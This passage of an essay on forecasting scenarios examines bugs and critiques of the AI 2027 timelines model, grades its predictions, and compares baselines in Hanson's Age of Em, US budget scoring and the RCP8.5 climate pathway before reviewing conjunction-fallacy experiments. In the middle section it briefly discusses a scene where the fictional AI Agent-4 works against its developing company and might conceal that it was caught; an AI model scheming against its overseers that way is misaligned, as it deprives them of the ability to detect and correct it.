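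He also ran the model backwards. Its factor for how much AI tools speed up AI research was 1.1 in 2025 and rose as AI improved, but for 2022 it came out at about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. In December 2025 the team accepted in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that this was a bug. The code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and the eventual speed-up of 8.5, which made the factor 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. Fixing this made the median arrival date nine months later.

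| What titotal criticised | What the team did |
|---|---|
| The speed-up from AI tools fell below 1 in the past | Fixed the bug, which delayed the median by nine months |
| A curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark never entered the simulation | Clarified the text and dropped the benchmark from the next model |
| One argument for acceleration pointed the other way | Agreed to remove it |
| The best-known graph did not come from the model | Apologised and published a revised graph |
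| The superexponential curve had too much weight | Kept it, and said that it had deserved more |

After the team incorporated Johnson's points and made a few small fixes of its own, the median in the simpler version with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

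The graph on the *AI 2027* website is a good example of a specific claim exposing an error. It had a rising curve drawn through the time horizons of past models, and the caption said that each doubling got 15 per cent easier. Because the caption gave a number, titotal could check the curve against it. He found that going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and the next doubling took a year, which is a third less. He also noticed that the model itself used 10 per cent. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only a rough illustration. Much later, the team found that the code behind it had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15 per cent easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself, as they had intended.

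By then Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had shared versions of the graph with results from new AI models added, as weak evidence for their forecast. The team replied that the faulty curve was higher in 2025 than the real model's central path, so the same results would have looked even more favourable on a correct graph. They seem to be right about the direction of the error, but people had been judging the forecast by how well the data fitted a curve it had not produced.

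The errors were hard to find even though the code was public. Hundreds of people had reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before it was published. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had examined the code and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but who still missed much of what titotal found. titotal's critique was almost as long as the scenario itself. He wrote it in his spare time because the scenario kept spreading, so a detailed scenario with fewer readers might never have attracted such a critic.

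### Corrections that change little

*AI 2027* kept its story and its dates, partly because the team had never relied on the model alone. When they published, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028, after allowing for what they thought the model left out. The corrected median of November 2029 was close to Lifland's. In June 2025 he wrote that titotal's points would not significantly move the team's overall median, and he later added that they plausibly would. Readers could follow only part of this change of mind. As titotal complained, the team had published nothing about how they got from the models to their overall judgement, so critics could test the code but not the adjustment that came after it.

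A sound objection can also leave the text unchanged. In one branch of the story, the company catches its AI, Agent-4, working against it. Wei Dai, a well-known commenter on these subjects, asked why Agent-4 then lets people lock the memory it shares with its copies, since an AI that capable would surely know it had been caught. Kokotajlo called this a good objection (Kokotajlo et al.). He had thought of it before publication but kept the scene because he could imagine a few ways for it to make sense. He also suggested treating it as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending, a large concession given that the story has only two endings.

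Other corrections are true but hardly matter. The technology writer Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15 to 17 per cent. The team accepted this but noted that the computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 17 per cent is about six weeks of growth. In *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, Davies complained that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that don't support its predictions. This matters if the team relied on a report for a number it doesn't contain, because the number then loses its support. If the team reached the number by its own judgement and added the citation afterwards, the forecast is no worse than before.

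Critics can also spend their effort on questions that nobody needs to settle. In a comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo said that his story, if continued, would probably have reached Dyson swarms (vast numbers of solar collectors around the Sun) in about 2028 or 2029. A reader called this physically impossible. Kokotajlo asked for other disagreements, ideally about what would happen by 2026, but the discussion moved on to how quickly machines could take Mercury apart for materials. One commenter argued that the plan in a paper on the subject would break the second law of thermodynamics, because it needed 10^24 watts and sunlight could deliver at most 10^15 watts to the planet. One of the paper's authors answered that the plan relied on solar cells and microwave beams, not mirrors as the commenter had assumed. The commenter had also calculated the limit as if the Sun's radius were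 half a million times Mercury's. The real ratio is about 285, so the limit was millions of times too low.

The story ends in 2026 and contains no Dyson swarms, so none of this could have corrected it. A much shorter exchange in the same comments was more useful. A reader asked whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was really obsolete by the end of 2022, as the story had predicted. Kokotajlo thought it was, but admitted he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones available to the public.

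### A rival from the same date

In 2021, Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from *What 2026 looks like*. He asked anyone who later took this as a sign of poor judgement to produce a story they had written in 2021. He said he would "bow deeply in respect" if it was about as detailed as his and more accurate.

This is partly fair, because any story with that many claims will contain errors, and a list of them shows little about the author's judgement without something to compare it with. Hindsight also makes the true course of events look more obvious than it was, and a rival story written at the same time guards well against that. He had posted the story partly to get feedback, so he was not trying to silence objections in general.

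But hardly anyone writes such stories, and nobody can go back to 2021 and write one. A critic who didn't write a rival story then may have had worse judgement than Kokotajlo, or may have been working on something else. The demand for equal detail is harder to justify, because it would have required people who thought long, specific stories were misleading to write one. A fairer test would let critics put probabilities on the claims in Kokotajlo's story, or on a few important ones, and compare those with his.

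The demand is also not a valid reply to criticism of an argument or a calculation. The bug titotal found was real even though he refused to offer a model of his own, which he said would probably be very shaky too. He advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. He did enter the team's contest with a scenario called "Slopworld", and *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* commends him for it but notes that he specifically says it is not a forecast.

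In 2025 Kokotajlo asked a sceptic for something easier, a sketch of the next one to three years in as much detail as the sceptic could manage. Some readers disliked even this, because they thought such requests might drive away people who had useful objections but no wish to write a story, and that there were easier ways to settle a disagreement. Others answered that there was plenty of vague criticism but few concrete stories. The exchange suggests that a few specific claims can be enough without a full story. The sceptic predicted no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, and Kokotajlo put the chance of superhuman coders by mid-2028 at 50 per cent. Within a few messages they had agreed to watch METR's time horizon in the meantime, and Kokotajlo had said he would push his dates back significantly if it fell behind its trend.

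## Measuring events, changed assumptions and policies against the baseline

Kokotajlo and the sceptic agreed to watch a single number. With a full scenario, people can compare actual events against a whole baseline, see how the picture changes if one assumption is different, and estimate what a new policy would achieve. Each comparison measures a difference from the baseline, so a mistake in the baseline can carry over into the result.

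### A pace for real events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measure real-world progress against the scenario. For each quantity in the scenario that they can check or estimate, they calculate a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity is growing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. They then lengthen or shorten the rest of the scenario's timeline to match.

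One of the numbers was the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs in software. The starting point was 72 per cent, and the team predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent. The simplest way to grade this is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19.

By this method, scores rose at about a fifth of the predicted pace. But the result depends on the date of the calculation. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81 per cent. If "mid-2025" runs to the end of August, the team had predicted a rise of 13 points in five months, or 2.6 points a month. The actual rise was 9 points in nine months, or 1 point a month, which is 0.38 times the predicted pace.

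*Checking in on AI-2027*, a blog post from autumn 2025, assessed the same period much more favorably, putting progress roughly one month behind the scenario. For a prediction made five months ahead, a one-month delay means progress at 5/6, or 0.83, of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event due after 33 months would arrive more than six months late.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress across all the quantities was at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

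### What goes into the average

The 65 per cent is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, but the leading company in the story reached that value in June. METR's time horizon received two grades for its growth, 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's original model and 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph that titotal had criticised.

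The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that these figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule.

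Suppose the seven predictions about computing all have a pace of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 0.5. The average over predictions is 11/15, or 0.73, while the average over the five categories is 3/5, or 0.6. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer averaging over categories because they are much less certain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing than about how fast companies will build data centres. That is a good reason, but it would be more convincing if a team announced its method along with its scenario, before anyone could know how that choice would affect the result.

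The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, the quantity that matters most to the plot, got the lowest grade, with a pace of only 17 per cent. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65 per cent mostly reflected other things. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the starting point, April 2025.

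Suppose they had put the speed-up at 25 per cent in 2025 and predicted 55 per cent a year later, but now think the true figures were 5 and 30. The speed-up has then risen by 5 of the expected 30 points (17 per cent) measured from the old starting point, but by 25 points (83 per cent) measured from the new one. So the 17 per cent is misleading as a measure of speed. The critic still had a point, because even at 25 points a year the speed-up would reach the predicted 55 per cent a year late.

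In July 2026 AI Futures Project added a note that the overall pace looked more like 75 per cent. In a fuller update that August, the team gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the choice of measures and averaging. Some of the rise came from events. Valuations, for example, had been growing at 44 per cent of the predicted pace in the February grading and were about on schedule a few months later. But the team had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but it means the February and August figures cover different sets of claims, so the difference between them is a poor measure of how much AI progress sped up.

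The least accurate forecast in August was for a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which had not changed. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. The team may be right, but forecasters rarely look for a better measure when their forecast turns out to be accurate.

The people who wrote the scenario also choose which claims to grade, estimate quantities that nobody can observe, and set the weights. They publish their estimates in a spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculations, and they report misses. They called the mid-2026 part of the story "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. They had given the leading company a lead of three to nine months but found that it was two months at most. They also admitted that one passage they marked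 as correct had already been true when they published it. None of this replaces an outside grader, who might have chosen other claims.

A multiplier also assumes that the world is following the same path as the story, only faster or slower. The team's method includes a check for whether events are "veering off in a different direction", but the check is a matter of judgement. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and that getting the first right does not imply that the second will happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo would accept part of this, since they guessed in February that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the jump would begin in 2027. In practice, Kokotajlo gave the comparison with the story little weight, and in August he moved his forecast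 for automated coding only one month earlier because of it.

### Five months ahead

On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the most important quantity in *AI 2027*, how much AI speeds up AI progress, was five months ahead of the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic, an AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The factor applies to the overall pace of progress, and they consider speeding that up 1.7 times a much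 bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The same formula converts that range to an AI-driven factor of 1.2 to 2.4, so "five months ahead" is the middle of a wide range. Outsiders cannot narrow it much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

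Less than three months earlier, the authors had published forecasts from their own model, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave a chance of under 4 per cent to an AI-driven factor of 1.7 or more by November. A miss this large could be bad luck, but it should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone was 80 per cent confident in it and gave the other 20 per cent to a rival model in which such an acceleration had a 30 per cent chance. If the acceleration then happened, their confidence in the first model should fall to about 35 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.04 is about half of 0.2 × 0.3. Their confidence should fall less if METR's estimate might be wrong.

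Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and could not reach strong conclusions, but they still changed their forecasts a great deal. Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now they all expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed things down. In one method, they kept only the runs of the old model that reached a factor of 1.7 in November, and the median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. This estimate relies on the small share of runs that happened to fit, and it is sensitive to what else the runs have to match. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

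In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under half. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He also thought most of the evidence had been available for months, and that people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier. The team's August update partly supports that criticism, because it already cited surveys in which Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months.

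### Claims that are half right

The period covered by *What 2026 looks like* has now ended. Collier went through it with Kokotajlo in 2026 and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Some were simple and correct. For example, Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that training costs would pass $100 million and that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup them, and both happened. Many others contain several details, some of which were right and some wrong.

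| Prediction in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The United States and China fight over chips in 2024 | American export restrictions began in late 2022 |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025 | A system called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI |
| Technology from Diplomacy leads to working AI assistants in 2026 | The assistants arrived, but from training on mathematics, coding and web research |
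| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Billions do, by Kokotajlo's count |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
| AI drives political groups onto separate versions of the internet by 2026 | Some separate social networks exist, but AI did not create them |

Zero of the six predictions count as correct if the event, date, numbers and cause must all be right, but four do if the main event only has to have happened at some point. These six are not a fair sample of the essay, but they show how much the score can depend on the grading rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed the dates for chips and Diplomacy among the exceptions.

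The generous rule has a drawback that follows from Popper's point about content. In 2021, "AI will play Diplomacy well at some point before 2026" was a safer claim than "AI will play Diplomacy well in 2025", so it earns less credit for coming true. Predicting an event too late is also a different error from predicting it too early. Kokotajlo put both the chip restrictions and Diplomacy too late, but in predicting the chip shortage he expected new factories too soon. In a single score for dates, these errors would cancel out. A better procedure is to split each sentence before grading into separate claims about the event, a range of dates and the cause.

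Some claims are hard to grade even then. Kokotajlo had predicted a flood of effective AI propaganda. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run such campaigns do not publish their results.

When Collier asked how much this record should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said somewhat. The later scenario extends fewer years ahead, which makes it easier to get right, but it involves more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion and AI systems that keep learning after release. His record covers the step from systems that predict text to systems that act as agents, but nothing comparable to AI taking over AI research.

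### Changing one assumption

A variation changes one thing in the baseline and traces the consequences. Hanson kept his baseline simple partly so that other people could do this. Sandberg suggested choosing among the many possible variations by looking for the smallest change that would overturn the outcome. If that change is tiny, the outcome is fragile, and readers know which part of the baseline it depends on.

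*The Age of Em* assumes that governments do not jointly restrict copying. Suppose instead that they license copies so that the number of ems can double only once a year, although factories could supply enough hardware for monthly doubling. Suppose also that an hour of em work is worth $20 and the hardware for it costs $2.

A licence is now worth up to $18 an hour to whoever holds it. If each em owns its own licence, competition no longer pushes its pay down, and it can earn close to $20. If firms own the licences, ems still compete for a limited number of places and earn about $2. Restricting copying therefore overturns Hanson's prediction of subsistence wages only if someone also gives the licences to the ems.

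His claim about selection holds in both cases and may even become stronger, because an employer with limited places has more reason to fill each one with an excellent worker. Clans also remain. Growth slows, because an economy cannot grow much faster than its workforce for long unless technology makes up the difference.

| | Baseline | Ems own the licences | Firms own the licences |
|---|---|---|---|
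| Hourly wage | About $2 | About $20 | About $2 |
| Whom employers copy | The most productive few | The same | The same |
| Time for the economy to double | A month | About a year | About a year |

An economy that doubles every year grows far more slowly than Hanson's baseline but still 15 times as fast as today's. The licences therefore don't change whether growth is explosive, but their effect on wages depends on who owns them.

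Sandberg's test can also show how complete the restriction has to be. Suppose that countries with a tenth of the world economy refuse to join, and that their economies double every month while the rest double every year. The holdouts overtake everyone else when 2^(11t/12) = 9, where t is the number of months, which is after about three and a half months. With only a hundredth of the world economy, they need a little over seven. This calculation leaves out trade, sanctions and war, any of which could stop the holdouts. But it shows that a treaty covering 99 per cent of the world economy would delay Hanson's baseline by well under a year unless its members could also control the remaining 1 per cent. This supports Hanson's view that only strong global coordination could restrict copying.

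Sandberg's test finds the weak points in a scenario but doesn't show how likely they are to fail, because a small change is not necessarily a likely one. The test also requires that only one thing changes. The two endings of *AI 2027* seem to diverge because of a single decision, whether the company slows down after finding evidence against Agent-4. If Wei Dai's objection is right, the slowdown ending also depends on an AI letting people lock its shared memory when it could have guessed why. Comparing the two endings would then overstate the effect of the company's decision.

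### A budget baseline that nobody expects to come true

The baseline for a policy is a projection of the world without it. The US Congressional Budget Office, a non-partisan agency that estimates the cost of bills, regularly projects federal spending, revenue and deficits for about ten years ahead, assuming that current laws generally stay as they are. If a tax cut is due to expire, the agency assumes that it will, even if most of Congress wants to keep it. Budget law makes some exceptions, for instance for certain large spending programmes. The agency states that the baseline is not a forecast. A bill's cost is the projected deficit with the bill minus the deficit in the baseline.

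Comparing a bill with the baseline can show what the bill costs even when the baseline is badly wrong about the deficit. Suppose the baseline deficit is $1,900 billion and a bill would raise it to $2,000 billion. If a slump then adds $300 billion to both figures, the bill still costs $100 billion, because the error cancels. The error does not cancel when the bill's cost depends on the part of the forecast that was wrong. For example, a payment of $5,000 to every unemployed person costs $35 billion if 7 million people are out of work and $70 billion if the slump doubles that number.

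The choice of baseline can change a cost into a saving. Large tax cuts passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. The budget office estimated that the Senate's 2025 bill, which extended the cuts and made many other changes, would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline in which the cuts continued whether or not the bill passed. The same bill would reduce deficits by about half a trillion dollars compared with that baseline.

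Because the rules are public and mostly fixed, members of Congress can compare bills and see when somebody has switched baselines. Writers of AI scenarios have no such rules. They choose the baseline, the policy and the policy's effects themselves, so a reader has to check all three.

### Writing a policy into the story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes a way to test policies without arithmetic. Someone with a policy proposal should try to write a plausible, concrete scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest. If they cannot write one, that is a warning sign about the proposal.

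One proposal is that governments should respond to AI with retraining schemes, as they have to earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, people retrain for manual jobs, so the writer has to say how many such jobs there are and how long automated researchers will need to build robots that can do them too. A call to "beat China" in a race to advanced AI is similarly incomplete, because the writer still has to decide what the United States would do with a one-year lead.

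The test changed the team's own plan. In the scenario they were then writing, the United States and China agree to pause before either develops a superhuman coder. The team realised that neither side could easily trust such an agreement without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They say this also changed which policies they want governments to pursue now. A list of recommendations could have included both the pause and the verification without anyone noticing that the verification technology had to come years before the pause.

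AI Futures Project treats the test as a minimum standard. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a builder who has no blueprint, but submitting one is not enough to deserve the contract. The organisation also concedes that the exercise has drawbacks, including false confidence.

A policy's failure on the test is harder to interpret than the comparison with a blueprint suggests, because the result depends on the baseline. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to make its research 50 times faster while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm does little in that scenario, because the company must risk losing either control of its AI or its lead, and a lawsuit would come too late to matter. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would start from a world where the courts still have time to act, and liability might work well there.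 AI Futures Project accepts this and welcomes the argument about which world is more likely. That argument is useful, but the policy's failure may show only that two people have different baselines.

A commenter on the post thought the question about everyone's interests would mislead people about leaders such as Donald Trump, who sometimes act from pride or on a whim. If writers remove every irrational decision from a story, it will be more orderly than the real world in which their policy has to work.

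### A recommended path and a moving default

The team published the scenario it had been writing, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but a deal between the United States and China in 2029 begins a delay to 2040. All AI research then becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it predicts what would follow if they did. The later part of the story is therefore a set of conditional predictions, which nobody will be able to grade unless something close to the plan happens. The team also contrasts Plan A with four other plans, labelled B, C, D and S, which cover the main alternative responses by the United States. This helps because a reader can prefer Plan A to doing nothing and still think one of the others is better.

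A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement questioned the story's politics. The reader thought it assumed that by 2028 American leaders would see AI as AI safety researchers do, as a race inseparable from relations with China. The reader also asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, which might appeal to politicians more than a complicated treaty. If a government takeover is the more likely response to public alarm, the story's default is wrong, and so is any estimate of what the plan adds to it.

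The default changed within four months anyway. In November the same organisation forecast a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If that happens, a deal in 2029 will come too late. The team now advised pausing or substantially slowing the most advanced AI development, ideally with an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. The plan's individual policies may still be good, and the work on verification would matter even more. But the plan's dates helped make it a concrete story, and they depended on a default that the team no longer expects.

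### The climate pathway that was too high

Climate researchers have much longer experience of a baseline going wrong. RCP8.5 is a greenhouse gas pathway with very high emissions and no new climate policy, in which coal use roughly quintuples by 2100. The 8.5 is the extra heating in that year, in watts per square metre. Its developers meant it as a high-end case, but many scientific papers and news stories called it "business as usual", as if the world were heading there without further action.

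Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* shows how much the choice of baseline can change an estimate of progress. The world now seems to be on course for roughly 2.8°C of warming by 2100. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C, so measured against it, policy and cheaper technology have already prevented 1.7°C of warming. But RCP8.5 was at the high end of the pathways that researchers had produced for a world without climate policy. Those pathways averaged about 3.5°C, and measured against that average, the warming prevented is 0.7°C, a full degree less.

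Using RCP8.5 as the baseline also exaggerates what future policies would do. A plan to limit warming to 2°C appears to prevent 2.5°C of warming compared with RCP8.5, but it prevents only 0.8°C compared with the present course. Estimates of the damage from adopting no further policies are also too high. These errors do not cancel out as they can in a budget estimate, because the damage from each extra degree depends on how hot the world already is.

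Researchers argued for years about whether the pathway was unlikely. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that presenting it as business as usual was misleading. Later that year Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1 per cent. That match was weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had barely begun to separate by 2020 and the enormous growth in coal that this one assumed came later. Similarly, a good match with the first two years of *AI 2027* does little to confirm the leap in its third.

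The argument has since become political. In May 2026 President Trump declared "good riddance" to RCP8.5, and McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) responded in *Factcheck* to what they called his false claims about the scenario and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke Jr. (2026), a long-standing critic of the pathway, writes that its misuse began early and grew because nobody corrected it. He accuses Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of reviving that misuse in another form by describing the newest climate scenarios in the *New York Times* as alarming "forecasts". Pielke is right that the scenarios are not forecasts, but a high scenario is still useful because people who design flood defences need to know what a bad outcome would look like, and they can use one without believing that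 it is the default.

Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, give the new scenarios different purposes. High scenarios explore severe risks, medium ones follow current policy, and low ones fit existing international agreements. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* notes that, of the seven scenarios, the highest has lower emissions than its predecessor and the lowest has higher ones. MatthewDahlhausen (2026), in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, points out that none is labelled "baseline". The scenarios instead represent less, current and more climate policy, and the current-policy scenario leads to about 2.9°C of warming.

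This is close to the budget office's solution. Analysts can measure what a new climate law would add against the current-policy scenario, which follows a clear rule. They cannot use that scenario to measure what existing policies have already achieved, because they would need to compare it with a world in which nobody adopted them. Skeptical Science used the average of the old no-policy pathways for that comparison, but acknowledged that nobody knows where in their range the world would have ended up, or whether it would have fallen outside it.

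## What detail does to confidence

RCP8.5 was meant as a high-end case, but many readers took it for the expected future. Some were careless, but experiments since the 1970s suggest a more general cause. People tend to judge an event more likely after they have read about, imagined or explained one specific way it could happen. The evidence for this effect is strongest for readers and weaker for authors, who may spend months on one picture of the future. There is little evidence beyond anecdote for its effect on public debate.

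### An invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment on scenarios with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations some time in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

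The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers. Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the two together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters who read the longer description gave it more than three times the probability. The same forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood.

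| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic break, with an invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| 30 per cent drop in American oil use, with a dramatic price rise | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people, with a Californian earthquake | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are. An invasion would quite probably have led to a diplomatic break, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both would happen. A reader of *The Age of Em* makes a similar mistake by remembering only the 80 per cent from "subsistence wages are 80 per cent likely if ems come first".

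The causal link seems to matter more than the extra fact. In another of their experiments, students judged whether it was more probable that Mr F, picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Most students (58 per cent) wrongly chose the second. When the question instead paired Mr F's heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G, only 29 per cent made the error.

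Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students ranked the conclusions that police might reach about a businessman with a smuggling conviction. Twenty-three per cent thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent among students whose version added that he did so to stop the employee talking to the police.

Baseline scenarios are full of causes and motives. Hanson derives low wages from copying, and *AI 2027* gives reasons for what its presidents and AI systems do. Claims that support one another are more likely to be true together than unrelated claims, but readers seem to find a connected story more credible than that support justifies.

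The Istanbul result can also be read more charitably. Forecasters who saw the word "Poland" learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may never have considered, so perhaps 0.47 per cent was sensible and 0.14 per cent was too low. A detailed scenario could therefore correct a reader who had overlooked something. The two averages still contradict each other, and the experiment can't show which was closer to the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about probabilities this small. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to assess probabilities.

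They also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't measure how often people make them in ordinary life. *AI 2027* is also far longer than a description of two events. A story of that length could inflate a reader's estimate of its probability much further, or it could give a sceptical reader more places to stop believing it.

### Counting cases

Small changes to a question can remove most of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had also had one. They then varied the form of the answer.

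| Form of the answer | Students who gave the second group a higher number |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Someone who pictures a hundred men can see that the older heart patients are only some of the heart patients. Scenario authors could easily use the same format. With the invented probabilities from the start of the report, ems come first in 20 futures out of 100. In 16 of those 20, most wages also fall to subsistence, and in 8 of those 16, the economy also doubles every month. Few readers would then think that all three developments together were more likely than ems coming first.

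Explaining the logic can also help. Students could bet on one of several sequences of rolls of a coloured die, and many preferred a sequence that was a shorter option with an extra roll in front, even though the shorter one had to appear whenever the longer one did. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other students the arguments for each choice, 76 per cent picked the correct argument. The question didn't contain the word "probable", so the bets also count against the idea that people had merely misunderstood that word.

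But the students in the health survey saw both questions, while someone reading a scenario usually sees only the long version. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether counting still helps when each person sees only one description. Hertwig had argued that it would if the wording was clear, but Kahneman doubted it. They designed the experiments together, and Mellers collected the data as arbiter.

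They used a well-known character called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. In the original studies, most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone who was either, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so the team also tried a version with "and are", which is harder to misread. The numbers below are average estimates out of 100 women like Linda. The last row comes from *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the test online with 1,032 people, following a plan registered in advance.

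| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers who "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with one other group to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, with no other groups | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, with five other groups | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication, with no other groups | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's clearer wording removed the effect only in the second experiment. Kahneman's explanation was that people analyse a question when it comes alone, but rely on stereotypes when they have other groups to compare. The replication included no other groups, yet people still estimated that there were about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers overall, whichever wording they saw. This counts against both men's accounts of the second experiment.

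The same people also judged James, a dropout from a bohemian family, and for him the effect disappeared. They estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15 in 100 were both Republicans and artists, correctly putting the combination lower. Across all the versions psychologists have tried, the share of people who make the error ranges from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent.

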